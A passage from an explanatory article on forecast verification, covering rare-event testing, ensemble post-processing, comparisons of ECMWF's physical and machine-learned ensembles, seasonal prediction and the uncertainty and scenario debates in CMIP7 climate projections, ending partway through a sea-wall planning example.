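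Testers can focus on dangerous events in two sound ways. They can select cases by the forecast, for instance by examining every occasion when the stated chance was above 20%, whether or not the event followed. Or they can keep all the cases and calculate the CRPS only for thresholds above a dangerous level. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this second method restored the correct order: the ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. But it hardly separated the ideal forecaster from someone who always gave climatology, who scored 0.019. In several of their other simulations, this weighted score was no better than an ordinary one at identifying the better forecaster.

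For the same reason, the eight-year test by Busker and colleagues is better evidence for early flood signals than the July 2021 floods alone.

### How many cases a rare event needs

Rare events are the hardest to check. Suppose a forecaster states a 1% chance of disaster and the true chance is 2%. This doubles the expected loss, but most records wouldn't reveal it. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a correct 1%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 2%, needs

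((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01)²

or roughly 800 independent forecasts. They would contain about eight disasters if the forecaster is right and sixteen if the true chance is twice as high.

| Stated chance | True chance | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | About 15 |
| 1% | 2% | About 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 8,000 |

Collecting 800 forecasts at one a day takes more than two years, and in practice more time is needed because the weather on neighbouring days is related. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) therefore advise caution about evaluations of machine-learned weather models, most of which have covered only one or a few years.

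Combining results from many places makes it easier to test forecasts of rare events, because an event such as a tropical cyclone may be rare in any one location but common worldwide. But a combined test shows only that the forecasts are reliable on average. The forecast probabilities could be too low in steep valleys and too high on plains, and these errors could cancel out in the total.

### Correcting forecasts from past errors

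Forecasters can correct an ensemble's faults using the same records that reveal them. Meteorologists call this post-processing. The simplest correction subtracts the average past error, so if an ensemble has been 2 °C too cold on average at a station, the forecaster adds 2 °C.

A widely used method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), also corrects the spread. It replaces the members with a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve for temperature, whose centre and width depend on the ensemble:

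centre = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that would have given the best CRPS over a period of past forecasts. If the ensemble's spread has been a useful guide to its error, d will be large; otherwise, d will be near zero and c will supply most of the width.

Suppose the past record gives a = 2, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5, and today's ensemble has a mean of 10 °C and a spread of 1 °C. The corrected forecast has a centre of 12 °C and a variance of 2.5, which is a spread of about 1.6 °C. The chance of more than 13 °C rises from about 0.1% to 26%. A grower who protects a crop when that chance reaches 10% would therefore act on the corrected forecast but not on the raw one.

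Kocsis and Baran tested this for wind, fitting the correction separately for each station and lead time using the previous 60 days. Over 79 days in autumn 2025, the raw forecasts of both ECMWF ensembles had a worse average CRPS than climatology. After correction, both were significantly better than climatology up to day 11. For strong winds, measured at the 95th percentile, the corrected forecasts beat climatology by more than 30% on the first day and remained significantly better until day 8.

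The raw ensembles' poor result is less serious than it seems because climatology had local information that they lacked. In this test, climatology consisted of the station's own 50 latest observations, so it reflected whether the station stood on an exposed hill or behind a building. The raw ensembles described only the nearest grid point. Much of the gain from correction probably came from adding this local information.

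Correction also changed the comparison between the two ensembles. The raw AIFS ENS forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physical ensemble's at every lead time. After EMOS, the physical ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) notes that comparing learned models with uncorrected physical models may favour the learned ones, but that the learned ones might benefit from correction too. For someone choosing a system, the corrected forecasts are the ones to compare.

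EMOS produces a separate distribution for each station and hour, so the results no longer show which towns flood together. This is a problem for anyone who needs the combined risk in several places. Methods that adjust each ensemble member separately can preserve this information.

### When a better score hides a worse forecast

Neural networks can learn more complicated corrections, but they can also improve the score without improving the forecast. The fair CRPS assumes that the members are independent draws, and some networks break that assumption by comparing all the members before adjusting each one.

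Roberts demonstrates the problem with a simple formula instead of a network. The example uses a ten-member ensemble that is perfectly reliable and so needs no correction. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance. Rescaling the members' mean and their distances from it to get the best fair CRPS makes those distances 23% larger, which improves the score but makes the forecast less reliable.

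Roberts found the same kind of excess spread with a network that corrected ECMWF's weekly temperature forecasts. An alternative network adjusted each member using the whole sequence of weeks but no information about the other members. It reduced the systematic errors and kept or improved reliability, whether Roberts trained it on three or nine members and applied it to nine or 100. Anyone who reports a better CRPS from a learned correction should therefore also report how well spread matches error.

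### The need for a long and comparable record

Every correction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Kocsis and Baran tried training on 30 days instead of 60, and the results became unstable beyond day 10. Even with 60 days, a few extremely strong winds sometimes produced absurd values, so they had to add a penalty to control the fit. They also tested quantile regression, a more flexible method with many more values to estimate, so they had to group the stations into 100 clusters to get enough data.

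Using a longer archive of old forecasts helps only partly, because each model upgrade changes the errors. A correction for a cold bias would make forecasts too warm after an upgrade that removed the bias. Reforecasts avoid this problem because they are forecasts of past dates made with today's model.

For its 46-day ensemble, ECMWF makes reforecasts every two days for the same calendar date in each of the previous 20 years. Each reforecast has 11 members, so one date takes 220 runs, more than twice as many as the 101-member forecast. This compromise covers many years but keeps each ensemble small, and Spaeth and Roberts warn that reliability slopes measured with 11 members don't apply directly to the 101-member forecast.

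The cases used to correct a forecast must also resemble the situation being forecast. ECMWF's forecasts were too cold during the warm spells of spring 2025. Subtracting the average error of the preceding weeks would have done little to fix this, because most of those weeks were not unusually warm. Forecasters have to estimate a correction for hot days from other hot days, which are rare in any record.

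Even the reforecasts may contain almost no cases comparable to the most extreme events, such as the rain of July 2021. A statistical correction could still have produced a number for that rain, but only by extrapolating from much drier days.

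## How well weather ensembles have done

ECMWF measures the progress of its ensemble by how many days ahead its forecasts stay useful. It uses forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up, where air pressure is 850 hPa, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. A forecast counts as useful if its CRPS is at least 25% lower than climatology's. ECMWF reports that the useful range grew by about a day and a half per decade between 1998 and 2022, or roughly three and a half days in all.

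Large errors have also become rarer. Haiden and colleagues count an ensemble forecast of near-surface temperature as having a large error if its CRPS is above 5 °C. The share of such forecasts fell from about 7% to 3% over the 20 years to 2025. These errors are still about twice as common in winter as in summer. For near-surface wind, the share of forecasts with a large error, defined as a CRPS above 4 metres per second, fell from just under 4% to 3% in recent years.

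Temperature forecasts have improved slightly faster at altitude than near the ground. Haiden (2026) examines ECMWF's single unperturbed forecast five days ahead in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*. The forecast's typical error has fallen by 40% since 1985 at 850 hPa, or about 1.3% a year, and by 25% in 30 years at weather stations near the ground, or about 1% a year.

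Temperatures near the ground are harder to forecast than those higher up, and Siberia shows why. Temperatures there vary only 20% more than in the US Midwest, but the five-day forecast error in 2025 was 70% larger, at 4.7 °C against 2.7 °C. Errors in forecasting the air above account for almost 60% of the near-surface error in the Midwest by day ten, but for almost none of it in Siberia in the first few days, because very cold air can sit on the ground with little connection to the air above. Better forecasts of the large-scale weather therefore do little to improve Siberian temperature forecasts for those first days.

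Scores also rise and fall because some years are easier to forecast than others. To allow for this, ECMWF compares its ensemble with forecasts from the older, fixed version of its model that produces ERA5. For example, ECMWF's rain forecasts began to score worse in 2022, but so did the old model's, so the cause was probably weather that was harder to forecast, not a fault in the newer model.

*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the November 2024 upgrade improved the ensemble's upper-air scores against this fixed benchmark more than any other single upgrade since 2011. The upgrade also cut the number of large temperature and wind errors near the ground by about 10%. Most of the temperature gain came early in the forecast. In the northern winter, the CRPS improved by 11% one day ahead but by only 2% ten days ahead. One reason is that ECMWF had begun using more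 temperature readings from weather stations to estimate the starting state, and a better start matters less as the days pass.

The next upgrade, in May 2026, had more mixed results. In *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) report that in tests before the launch, ensemble forecasts of near-surface temperature, humidity and cloud improved by 1–5%, but temperature forecasts in the tropics got worse by about as much. Scores for rain and near-surface wind fell by 1–3%, partly because ECMWF had deliberately reduced the spread.

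Germany's weather service has a better ensemble than ECMWF for near-surface temperature up to four days ahead, mostly because it continuously adjusts uncertain settings in its model to reduce recent errors. ECMWF plans a related adjustment for 2027.

### Where the spread matched the error

Haiden and colleagues found that in the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2024–25, the ensemble spread very closely matched the typical error of the ensemble mean for the height of the 500 hPa level, a measure of the large-scale flow. For temperature at 850 hPa, the spread was too small, by more than in previous years. ECMWF's ensembles of the 1990s were too narrow more generally, partly because until 1998 their members differed only in their starting states.

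An ensemble's spread can match its error on average without being larger on the days when the forecast is worse. To check whether it was larger on those days, Haiden and colleagues grouped forecasts by their spread and calculated the typical error of each group. One day ahead, the spread was only a moderate guide to which forecasts would go wrong. By day six it was a good one, and ECMWF's was the best overall among the centres compared. For near-surface temperature five days ahead, Haiden also found that the error, averaged over a large area, rose and fell from day to day with the spread. An unusually wide ensemble for next weekend is therefore a real warning of uncertainty, but differences in the spread for tomorrow are less reliable.

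### Learned against physical ensembles

AIFS ENS, the machine-learned ensemble that ECMWF has run since July 2025, beats ECMWF's physical ensemble on most measures. Lang and Magnusson found improvements of up to 25% for upper-air quantities. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's learned systems as a whole usually reduce error by 5–15%. For rain, the reduction is about 10%, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. In winter, AIFS ENS typically makes 10–20% fewer large errors in near-surface temperature five days ahead, and on some occasions it has made 50% fewer.

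The physical ensemble is still better for some quantities. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS, the learned ensemble, was worse for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, and for near-surface wind at weather stations. Its uncorrected wind forecasts were also worse in Kocsis and Baran's autumn 2025 test. But in an earlier ECMWF test, covering February to September 2024, AIFS ENS was better for near-surface wind in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran point out that the two tests used different dates and different sets of stations. A user who needs wind forecasts for particular sites should compare the two ensembles at those sites.

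The physical ensemble had too little spread for temperature at 850 hPa, whereas ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists too much spread for the learned ensemble between days two and eight. It also lists physically impossible patterns around high mountains such as the Andes, mainly after day ten.

Learned systems can also lose accuracy when their inputs are produced differently, a weakness that a table of scores for one year can't show. AIFS ENS starts from an analysis that the physical model helps to produce, so a change to the physical model changes its input. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF fed the first version analyses from the system planned for May 2026, although the network itself hadn't changed. ECMWF retrained the network on about five months of test data from the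 new system and launched the retrained network and the new system on the same day. Retraining removed the loss of accuracy except for a small one in the Arctic, which probably remained because the test data included so little winter sea ice. Users of a learned forecast therefore need to know whether the way its inputs are produced has changed since it was last tested.

More realistic physics doesn't always improve a forecasting system's verification scores. The new version of AIFS Single, ECMWF's learned system for single forecasts, reproduces the rising and sinking air of the tropical circulation much more realistically than the old one, but according to Clare and colleagues, this did not lead directly to better scores.

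### Record-breaking heat

A network trained on past weather might fail on unprecedented weather. ECMWF concluded in slides on its learned systems that they capture extremes but miss the magnitude of some types. A 2026 global study by Zhang and colleagues found that learned models underestimated record heat more than ECMWF's physical model did.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that such studies compared two different kinds of forecast. Networks trained on squared error forecast something close to an average, which is rarely extreme, whereas a single run of a physical model is one possible outcome and may be extreme. When a record was broken, ECMWF's single run was warmer than the mean of its physical ensemble more than 80% of the time. It therefore had a smaller error on those occasions, but this doesn't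 make it the better forecast over all days.

Wessel and colleagues compared different ensembles' forecasts of near-surface temperature in 2022, made from 12 hours to five days ahead for 351,848 grid cells on land. A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than anything in ERA5 for the same cell, month and hour between 1979 and 2017, so records could occur in any month. They scored every forecast, including those for days without a record, so exaggerating the heat would not have improved an ensemble's score.

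The forecasts compared were ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble, the same ensemble corrected with EMOS, and operational versions of two Google DeepMind systems, GenCast (56 members) and FGN (64 members).

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, improvement on the uncorrected physical ensemble (three days ahead) | Records observed for every 100 forecast (three days ahead) | Records hotter than every member (12 hours to five days ahead) |
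|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, uncorrected | – | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected with EMOS | 14% | 72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | About 95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 97 | 9–17% |

The middle column compares the sum of the probabilities that an ensemble gave to records with the number of records that occurred. The physical ensemble gave records too little probability. Its members were too close together, with a spread of only 65–70% of the error at short lead times and 88% at five days. The corrected version gave records too much probability, evidently because its bell curve extends too far at the hot end. That also helps explain why so few records were hotter than all its members. Counting only the missed records would have ranked the corrected version level with the two networks.

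Even a perfect ensemble would miss more than 1 in 51 records, because choosing record days afterwards favours days that turned out hotter than anyone could have predicted.

The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 records for 2022, counting each cell and time separately. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the two networks lost much of their lead, and for records three days ahead the physical ensemble had the better Brier score. Each network had learned the peculiarities of its own training data, so an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, did well against ERA5 and badly against the operational analysis.

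Thermometer readings provide a more independent test, although both analyses use them. At 5,778 stations, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physical ensemble's after 72 hours and 19% better after 84 hours. But half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the physical one.

The study gives strong evidence that learned ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 better than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But it covers only one year, and ECMWF has since halved the physical ensemble's grid spacing and widened its spread near the ground, so the gap may now be smaller. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to learn than extreme rain. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the networks could forecast rain or tropical cyclones more extreme than any in the historical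 record.

### Cyclone strength and local rain

Forecasters now predict a tropical cyclone's path much better than its strength. In the latest season that Haiden and colleagues assessed, the cyclone positions in ECMWF's single physics-based forecast were wrong by slightly less than 150 km on average three days ahead, the smallest error so far. The spread of positions in the ensemble had been a little too small for several years, but that season it was a little too large.

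AIFS Single predicts the position of cyclones as accurately as the physical model does, about half a day further ahead, but it makes them too weak. Its estimates of central pressure are worse than the physical model's for the first four days. After that they are better, because the physical model moves and weakens cyclones too slowly, which leaves its storms too intense for too long.

Not all learned models have this weakness. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says that Google DeepMind's model was already among the best for both path and strength by the end of the 2025 Atlantic season. ECMWF's physical ensemble has improved too. In tests of its May 2026 upgrade, forecasts of central pressure and maximum wind got better, while forecasts of position stayed about as accurate as before.

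Rain is harder to forecast than temperature because it can vary so much over a few kilometres. At weather stations outside the tropics, the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble for daily rainfall is only 10% better than climatology's by about day seven. Even the successful upgrade of November 2024 improved rain forecasts by no more than 1%. Some other centres' ensembles do better than ECMWF's in the first few days, although part of their lead may come from how each centre averages its data onto a common grid.

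A single score can hide a change that matters to people at risk of flooding, as it did with the May 2026 upgrade. Chevallier and colleagues split the CRPS by the amount of rain and found that forecasts of more than 10 mm in a day had improved. The overall score was slightly worse because the upgraded model produced light rain too often. In showery weather with wind from the sea, the upgrade also carries inland more of the rain that the old version wrongly dropped offshore, as it did in tests for Wales and the Baltic coast in late summer 2025.

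### Weeks three to six

After about two weeks, a forecast has lost most of the information in its starting state, but the slow influence of the ocean and land is still weak, so forecasters rely on a few large patterns that last for weeks. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of tropical storms that moves slowly eastwards. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, in which the air high above the Arctic warms by tens of degrees within days. This warming often affects the weather below for weeks.

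Forecasts for weeks three and four have improved slowly. One measure of their skill compares them with a simple forecast that week two's weather will continue. ECMWF's score on this measure jumped in recent winters, but Haiden and colleagues attribute the jump to the simple forecast, which did unusually badly because those winters had no long spells of settled weather.

Reforecasts, which give a longer record, show that skill at forecasting week-three temperature rose substantially between 2005 and 2012, then changed little for years. A second rise in 2020–21 came mainly from giving the reforecasts better starting states, which brought them closer to the quality of the real-time forecasts users already had. The committee that represents ECMWF's users reviewed the evidence in October 2025 and saw no robust increase yet in skill at forecasting warm summer and cold winter spells in weeks three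 and four.

Haiden found that the Extreme Forecast Index for temperature did better than chance up to week five, although its skill drops most just after week two and has shown no clear trend since 2020.

ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental machine-learning ensemble that forecasts up to six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps. It matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from week two to week six, has much smaller systematic errors, and predicts the storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation for about eight days longer. Forty-five of its members also predicted the sudden warming of 10 November 2026, 17 days ahead.

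Such events happen only a few times a year, so one good forecast of a warming is weak evidence, and even a full year of forecasts would be too short a test. ECMWF therefore left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and tested the system on those years.

Forecasts at this range also give only broad tendencies. On 29 November 2026 the new system forecast that the week of 21–28 December would be about 1 °C warmer than normal across most of Europe. ECMWF describes this as a shift in the odds rather than a precise forecast, so a cold Christmas in Berlin would not prove it wrong.

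### The season ahead

Seasonal forecasts depend mostly on the surface temperature of the tropical Pacific. ECMWF's system predicted the 2024 change from El Niño, the warm phase, to La Niña, the cool phase, well, although its early forecasts showed the change happening too fast. When the Pacific is near neutral, its temperature is less useful for forecasting. For the winter of 2024–25, the system correctly predicted extreme warmth in Siberia but missed the pattern of warm and cold areas in North America and the strong warmth in Australia. It did better for the northern summer of 2025, but did not indicate how extreme the June heat in southern Europe would be.

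It correctly predicted busier tropical cyclone seasons than usual, but was less accurate about how busy they would be. In May 2024 it predicted 23 named storms in the Atlantic, give or take four, and about twice the normal total storm energy. There were 18, and the total energy was about 20% above normal. For the South Indian Ocean, it predicted a slightly busy season of eight storms, give or take two, and 13 formed. Both storm counts were outside the predicted ranges.

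Seasonal reforecasts for 1993 to 2016 show high skill in most of the tropics and little or none in most of Europe. Pooling several centres' models adds some skill over Europe and Asia. Much of the extra spread in the pooled ensemble comes from the models' different biases, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the coming season is.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

The mean of some seasonal ensembles predicts the real world better than it predicts the ensemble's own members. This is a fault because in a reliable ensemble, reality behaves like one more member, so the mean should predict both equally well. In 2014 Adam Scaife and colleagues at the UK Met Office reported on winter forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference between the Azores and Iceland that largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, wet winter or a cold, dry one. Over 20 winters, the mean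 of their 24 members had a correlation of about 0.6 with the observed oscillation, but a much lower correlation with individual members.

Suppose that in a very large ensemble, the predictable part of the winter accounts for 4% of the variance of the members, and chance accounts for the other 96%. The ensemble mean then has a correlation of √0.04, or 0.2, with any one member. If its correlation with the real winters is 0.6, at least 0.6², or 36%, of the real variance must be predictable. The model therefore contains the right signal, but with at most a third of the amplitude it should have relative to the total variability.

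The percentages from such an ensemble are too cautious. If the ensemble mean is +0.2, in units of the oscillation's usual variation from winter to winter, counting members gives a 58% chance that the oscillation will be above average that winter. But past forecasts show that the real oscillation moves three times as far as the ensemble mean, so the best estimate is +0.6 and the chance is 77%. Weather ensembles are more often overconfident, and the usual correction, widening the spread, would make this one worse.

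Forecasters can correct for this by averaging many members, because the signal is small compared with the differences between them, and then scaling up the average by a factor estimated from past winters. Twenty winters is a small sample for estimating that factor. A correlation of 0.6 measured over twenty winters is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, and at 0.2 the paradox in the example would disappear. Other groups have since found the same mismatch in other models, but largely over the same winters. Researchers haven't settled on a cause, but one candidate is that passing storms in the models reinforce shifts in the jet stream too weakly.

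### One hurricane and one heatwave

People often judge forecasting systems by a famous success or failure. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin in north-west Florida as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models had at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, roughly 300 km further west. According to Meszaros, Google DeepMind's model predicted the correct part of Florida from the start.

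ECMWF's physical ensemble clearly failed to forecast the record heat in London on 19 July 2022. Four and a half days ahead, the physical and learned ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the physical members converged on a temperature that was too low. In both the 36-hour and 12-hour forecasts, all 50 members were below the actual temperature. In Wessel and colleagues' comparison, the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. All the systems captured the heat in Paris that day, but the learned ensembles' early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

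Neither case proves much on its own. If ten equally good models forecast a hurricane, one of them will come closest, and reporters will write about that one. The chance that the same model also comes closest in the next storm is one in ten. A failure like London's is just as easy to find. The outcome should exceed every member of a reliable 50-member ensemble one time in 51. Across the 351,848 land cells in the heat study, that would happen in about 6,900 at any given time, even if the ensemble had no faults.

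The evidence over many cases is stronger. London was part of a pattern: about four in ten of the year's records were hotter than every physical ensemble member. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that by 10 September 2026 DeepMind's model had the smallest average storm-track error of all publicly available guidance for the year, in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It was also more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. But the Atlantic results covered only storms below hurricane strength, because no hurricane formed there until October.

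DeepMind's success can't be credited to learned models in general. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) used a comparison by the company HurriLab to stress how much AI hurricane models differ.

### What made the record possible

Weather forecasters soon find out whether their forecasts were right. A centre that issues a five-day forecast every day gets 365 outcomes in about a year, at thousands of places, whereas one that forecasts the average winter gets one outcome a year and would need until the 2040s to collect 20 new ones.

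Centres can also check each other's forecasts, because they exchange scores under standards agreed through the World Meteorological Organization and ECMWF's TIGGE archive holds 20 years of their ensembles. The comparison with the German ensemble, in which ECMWF came second for the first four days, used this archive. Wessel and colleagues took most of their forecasts from another public archive, so other researchers can repeat the test with a different definition of a record or different data on the actual weather.

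ECMWF publishes its bad results along with its good ones. Every year it presents its scores to a committee of its member states, and it keeps public lists of known faults in both ensembles. In its summary for general readers, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF admits that it doesn't generally lead for weather near the surface, particularly at short range.

ECMWF uses these scores to guide the next revision of its ensemble. Before the November 2024 upgrade, it ran the new version for more than 400 past start dates between June 2022 and August 2024 and compared it with the old version for the same dates. Daily use then showed that the spread in near-surface wind was too large, and ECMWF reduced it in the next upgrade, 18 months later.

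## Climate projections, where few forecasts can be checked

A weather centre learns within days whether its forecast was right, but an estimate of how warm the world will be in 2100 can't be checked for more than 70 years. The answer also depends partly on how much coal, oil and gas people burn before then. Climate scientists therefore make projections, which are conditional statements that the world will probably warm by a certain amount if emissions follow a certain path. Real emissions never follow an assumed path exactly, so even in 2100 nobody will be able to check a projection from temperature measurements alone.

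Climate projections are possible despite the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Nobody can say whether 5 July 2060 will be hot in Madrid, but scientists can estimate how many very hot days Madrid will have per decade if the air contains a given amount of carbon dioxide. The starting state has little effect on that estimate, which depends mainly on the forcing (the change that greenhouse gases and other outside influences make to the Earth's energy balance) and on how strongly the climate responds.

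### Three sources of uncertainty

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. The first is internal variability, the climate's own fluctuations, which can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. The second is model uncertainty, because models project different amounts of warming in response to the same forcing. The third is uncertainty about future human emissions.

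Scientists sample internal variability by running one model many times under the same scenario, from slightly different starting states. Chaos makes the runs diverge, so one run has a string of cool years in the 2040s and another in the 2050s. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) used 50 such runs of a Canadian model, CanESM5.

Centres around the world compare their climate models by running them with the same inputs in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Sixth Assessment used the project's sixth round, CMIP6, and centres planned to start running the CMIP7 scenarios in spring 2026. Each scenario is an assumed path of emissions and land use.

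Hawkins and Sutton used 15 models and three scenarios from an earlier round. For the first decade ahead, internal variability accounted for 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions. In the fourth decade, differences between models dominated almost everywhere, and at high latitudes they made up more than 70% of the variance. By the ninth decade, the choice of scenario mattered most over much of the globe, although differences between models still mattered more at high latitudes.

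Unlike a weather forecast, a temperature projection is most informative several decades ahead. Relative to the expected warming, the uncertainty was smallest about 40 years ahead for the whole globe and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles. Before then, the warming is still small compared with chance fluctuations, and afterward the scenarios differ widely.

The share of uncertainty that comes from human choices depends on which scenarios the researchers include. If three scenarios lead to 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming, the variance between them is 0.67, but without the highest one it is 0.25. So this share doesn't measure how uncertain future emissions are. The other shares also depend on which quantity is projected. Hawkins concluded in *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change* that better models would reduce uncertainty more for temperature than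 for rainfall.

### The dispute over scenario probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios for the twenty-first century without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it. Two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

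Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, makes the fuller case for probabilities. Politicians have to weigh climate change against housing, health and security, and they can't do that if they know only the possible consequences. An asteroid 10 km wide would be a catastrophe, but hardly anyone works on preventing one, because the odds are about one in 100 million per year. If experts refuse to estimate the odds of each scenario, politicians will guess them instead. Schneider also thought it absurd to call the scenarios "equally sound", as most of the people who wrote them did. When he asked lecture audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing was more probable than one of fossil-fuelled personal gain, no more than half a dozen people out of thousands said yes, though this is evidence only of what the audiences believed.

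The case against probabilities begins with how emissions arise. They are the product of four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy

If a forecaster underestimates each factor's growth rate by half a percentage point a year, emissions after 80 years will be almost five times the forecast. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values to use in ranking the results. They warn that experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and that politicians will believe whichever experts suit them.

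People also react to forecasts. If a projection of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, the emissions scenario it assumed becomes less likely. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider such behaviour largely impossible to predict.

Even if a report gives no probabilities for its scenarios, readers may assign them implicitly. Averaging the results of 40 scenarios, for example, gives each a weight of 2.5%. But a probability for emissions in 2080 would rest on judgements that nobody can test for decades. Dessai and Hulme suggest using scenarios for what people do and probabilities for how the climate responds. In one of Schneider's calculations, for instance, the most fossil-intensive scenario led to more than 3.5 °C of warming before 2100 even with the middle estimate of the climate's response.

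Readers of a conditional report can assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. Suppose the chance of more than 3 °C of warming is 10% under a low scenario and 80% under a high one. Someone who gives the high scenario a 20% chance gets 24% overall, and someone who gives it 60% gets 52%. Since both accept the same physical estimates, they can see that their disagreement is about politics and technology.

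### The highest scenario and its replacements

The argument returned over the scenario RCP8.5 and its successor in CMIP6, SSP5-8.5. Both are named for a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 and assume that coal use will grow greatly. Many studies presented them as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading because the world was no longer on that path. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 still matched total emissions since 2005 better than the other scenarios did.

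Another reply, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), came from the DMDU Society, which specializes in decisions under deep uncertainty. It recommends looking for responses that many different scenarios have in common, and taking early steps that leave room to change course. By contrast, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and energy use, and finds SSP5-8.5 unlikely for the second half of the century.

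None of the seven new CMIP7 scenarios is that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judge such emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emission trends.

| Scenario | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies, and emissions are as high as plausible |
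| High-to-Low | Emissions stay high until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2 °C but doesn't return to 1.5 °C this century |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more than in Very Low, then returns to it by 2100 as people remove more greenhouse gas than they emit |
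| Very Low | Rapid cuts bring warming to 1.5 °C in 2100, after exceeding it by as little as plausible |

These scenarios again have no probabilities, because estimating them would take subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. Van Vuuren and colleagues still define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of occurring, and they expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle.

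Their preliminary estimates of warming by 2100, relative to 1850–1900, range from around 1.5 °C to almost 3.5 °C. *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a forum post, puts the current-policy scenario at around 2.9 °C. But the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimates assume, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from IAMC, the consortium of groups that model emissions, notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C.

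All seven scenarios assume that climate change doesn't itself damage the economy, which is hardest to believe for the High scenario. They also replace future volcanic eruptions with a constant average, so a large eruption could cool the real world for a year or two without showing that the models were wrong.

The results may also spread more widely than in CMIP6. In earlier rounds, scientists gave the models a set concentration of carbon dioxide for each year. In most CMIP7 runs, they will give the models only the emissions, and each model will calculate how much of the gas stays in the air. That amount differs between models, so a wider range would reflect an uncertainty that earlier rounds left out rather than a loss of knowledge.

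Van Vuuren and colleagues ask each centre for at least five runs per scenario, especially for the three low scenarios, which are hard to tell apart. Suppose a region's decade-average temperature varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and two scenarios differ by 0.2 °C there. With five runs of each, the sampling error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/5), or 0.19 °C, about as large as the difference. With 50 runs of each, the error is 0.06 °C.

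### Plans that suit a wide range of odds

Planners can often decide without agreeing on probabilities. Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the available policies and asking in which futures each one fails. The analyst runs a model thousands of times with different inputs, sorts the runs into those where a policy works and those where it doesn't, and then looks for a cheap way to protect against the failures. A conventional analyst would use the same runs to report the distribution of the results.

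In a made-up example, a coastal town must choose a sea wall. The costs, in millions of dollars, include flood damage.

| Option | Cost if the sea rises 0.5 m | Cost if it rises 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 70 |
| High wall | 16 | 16 |
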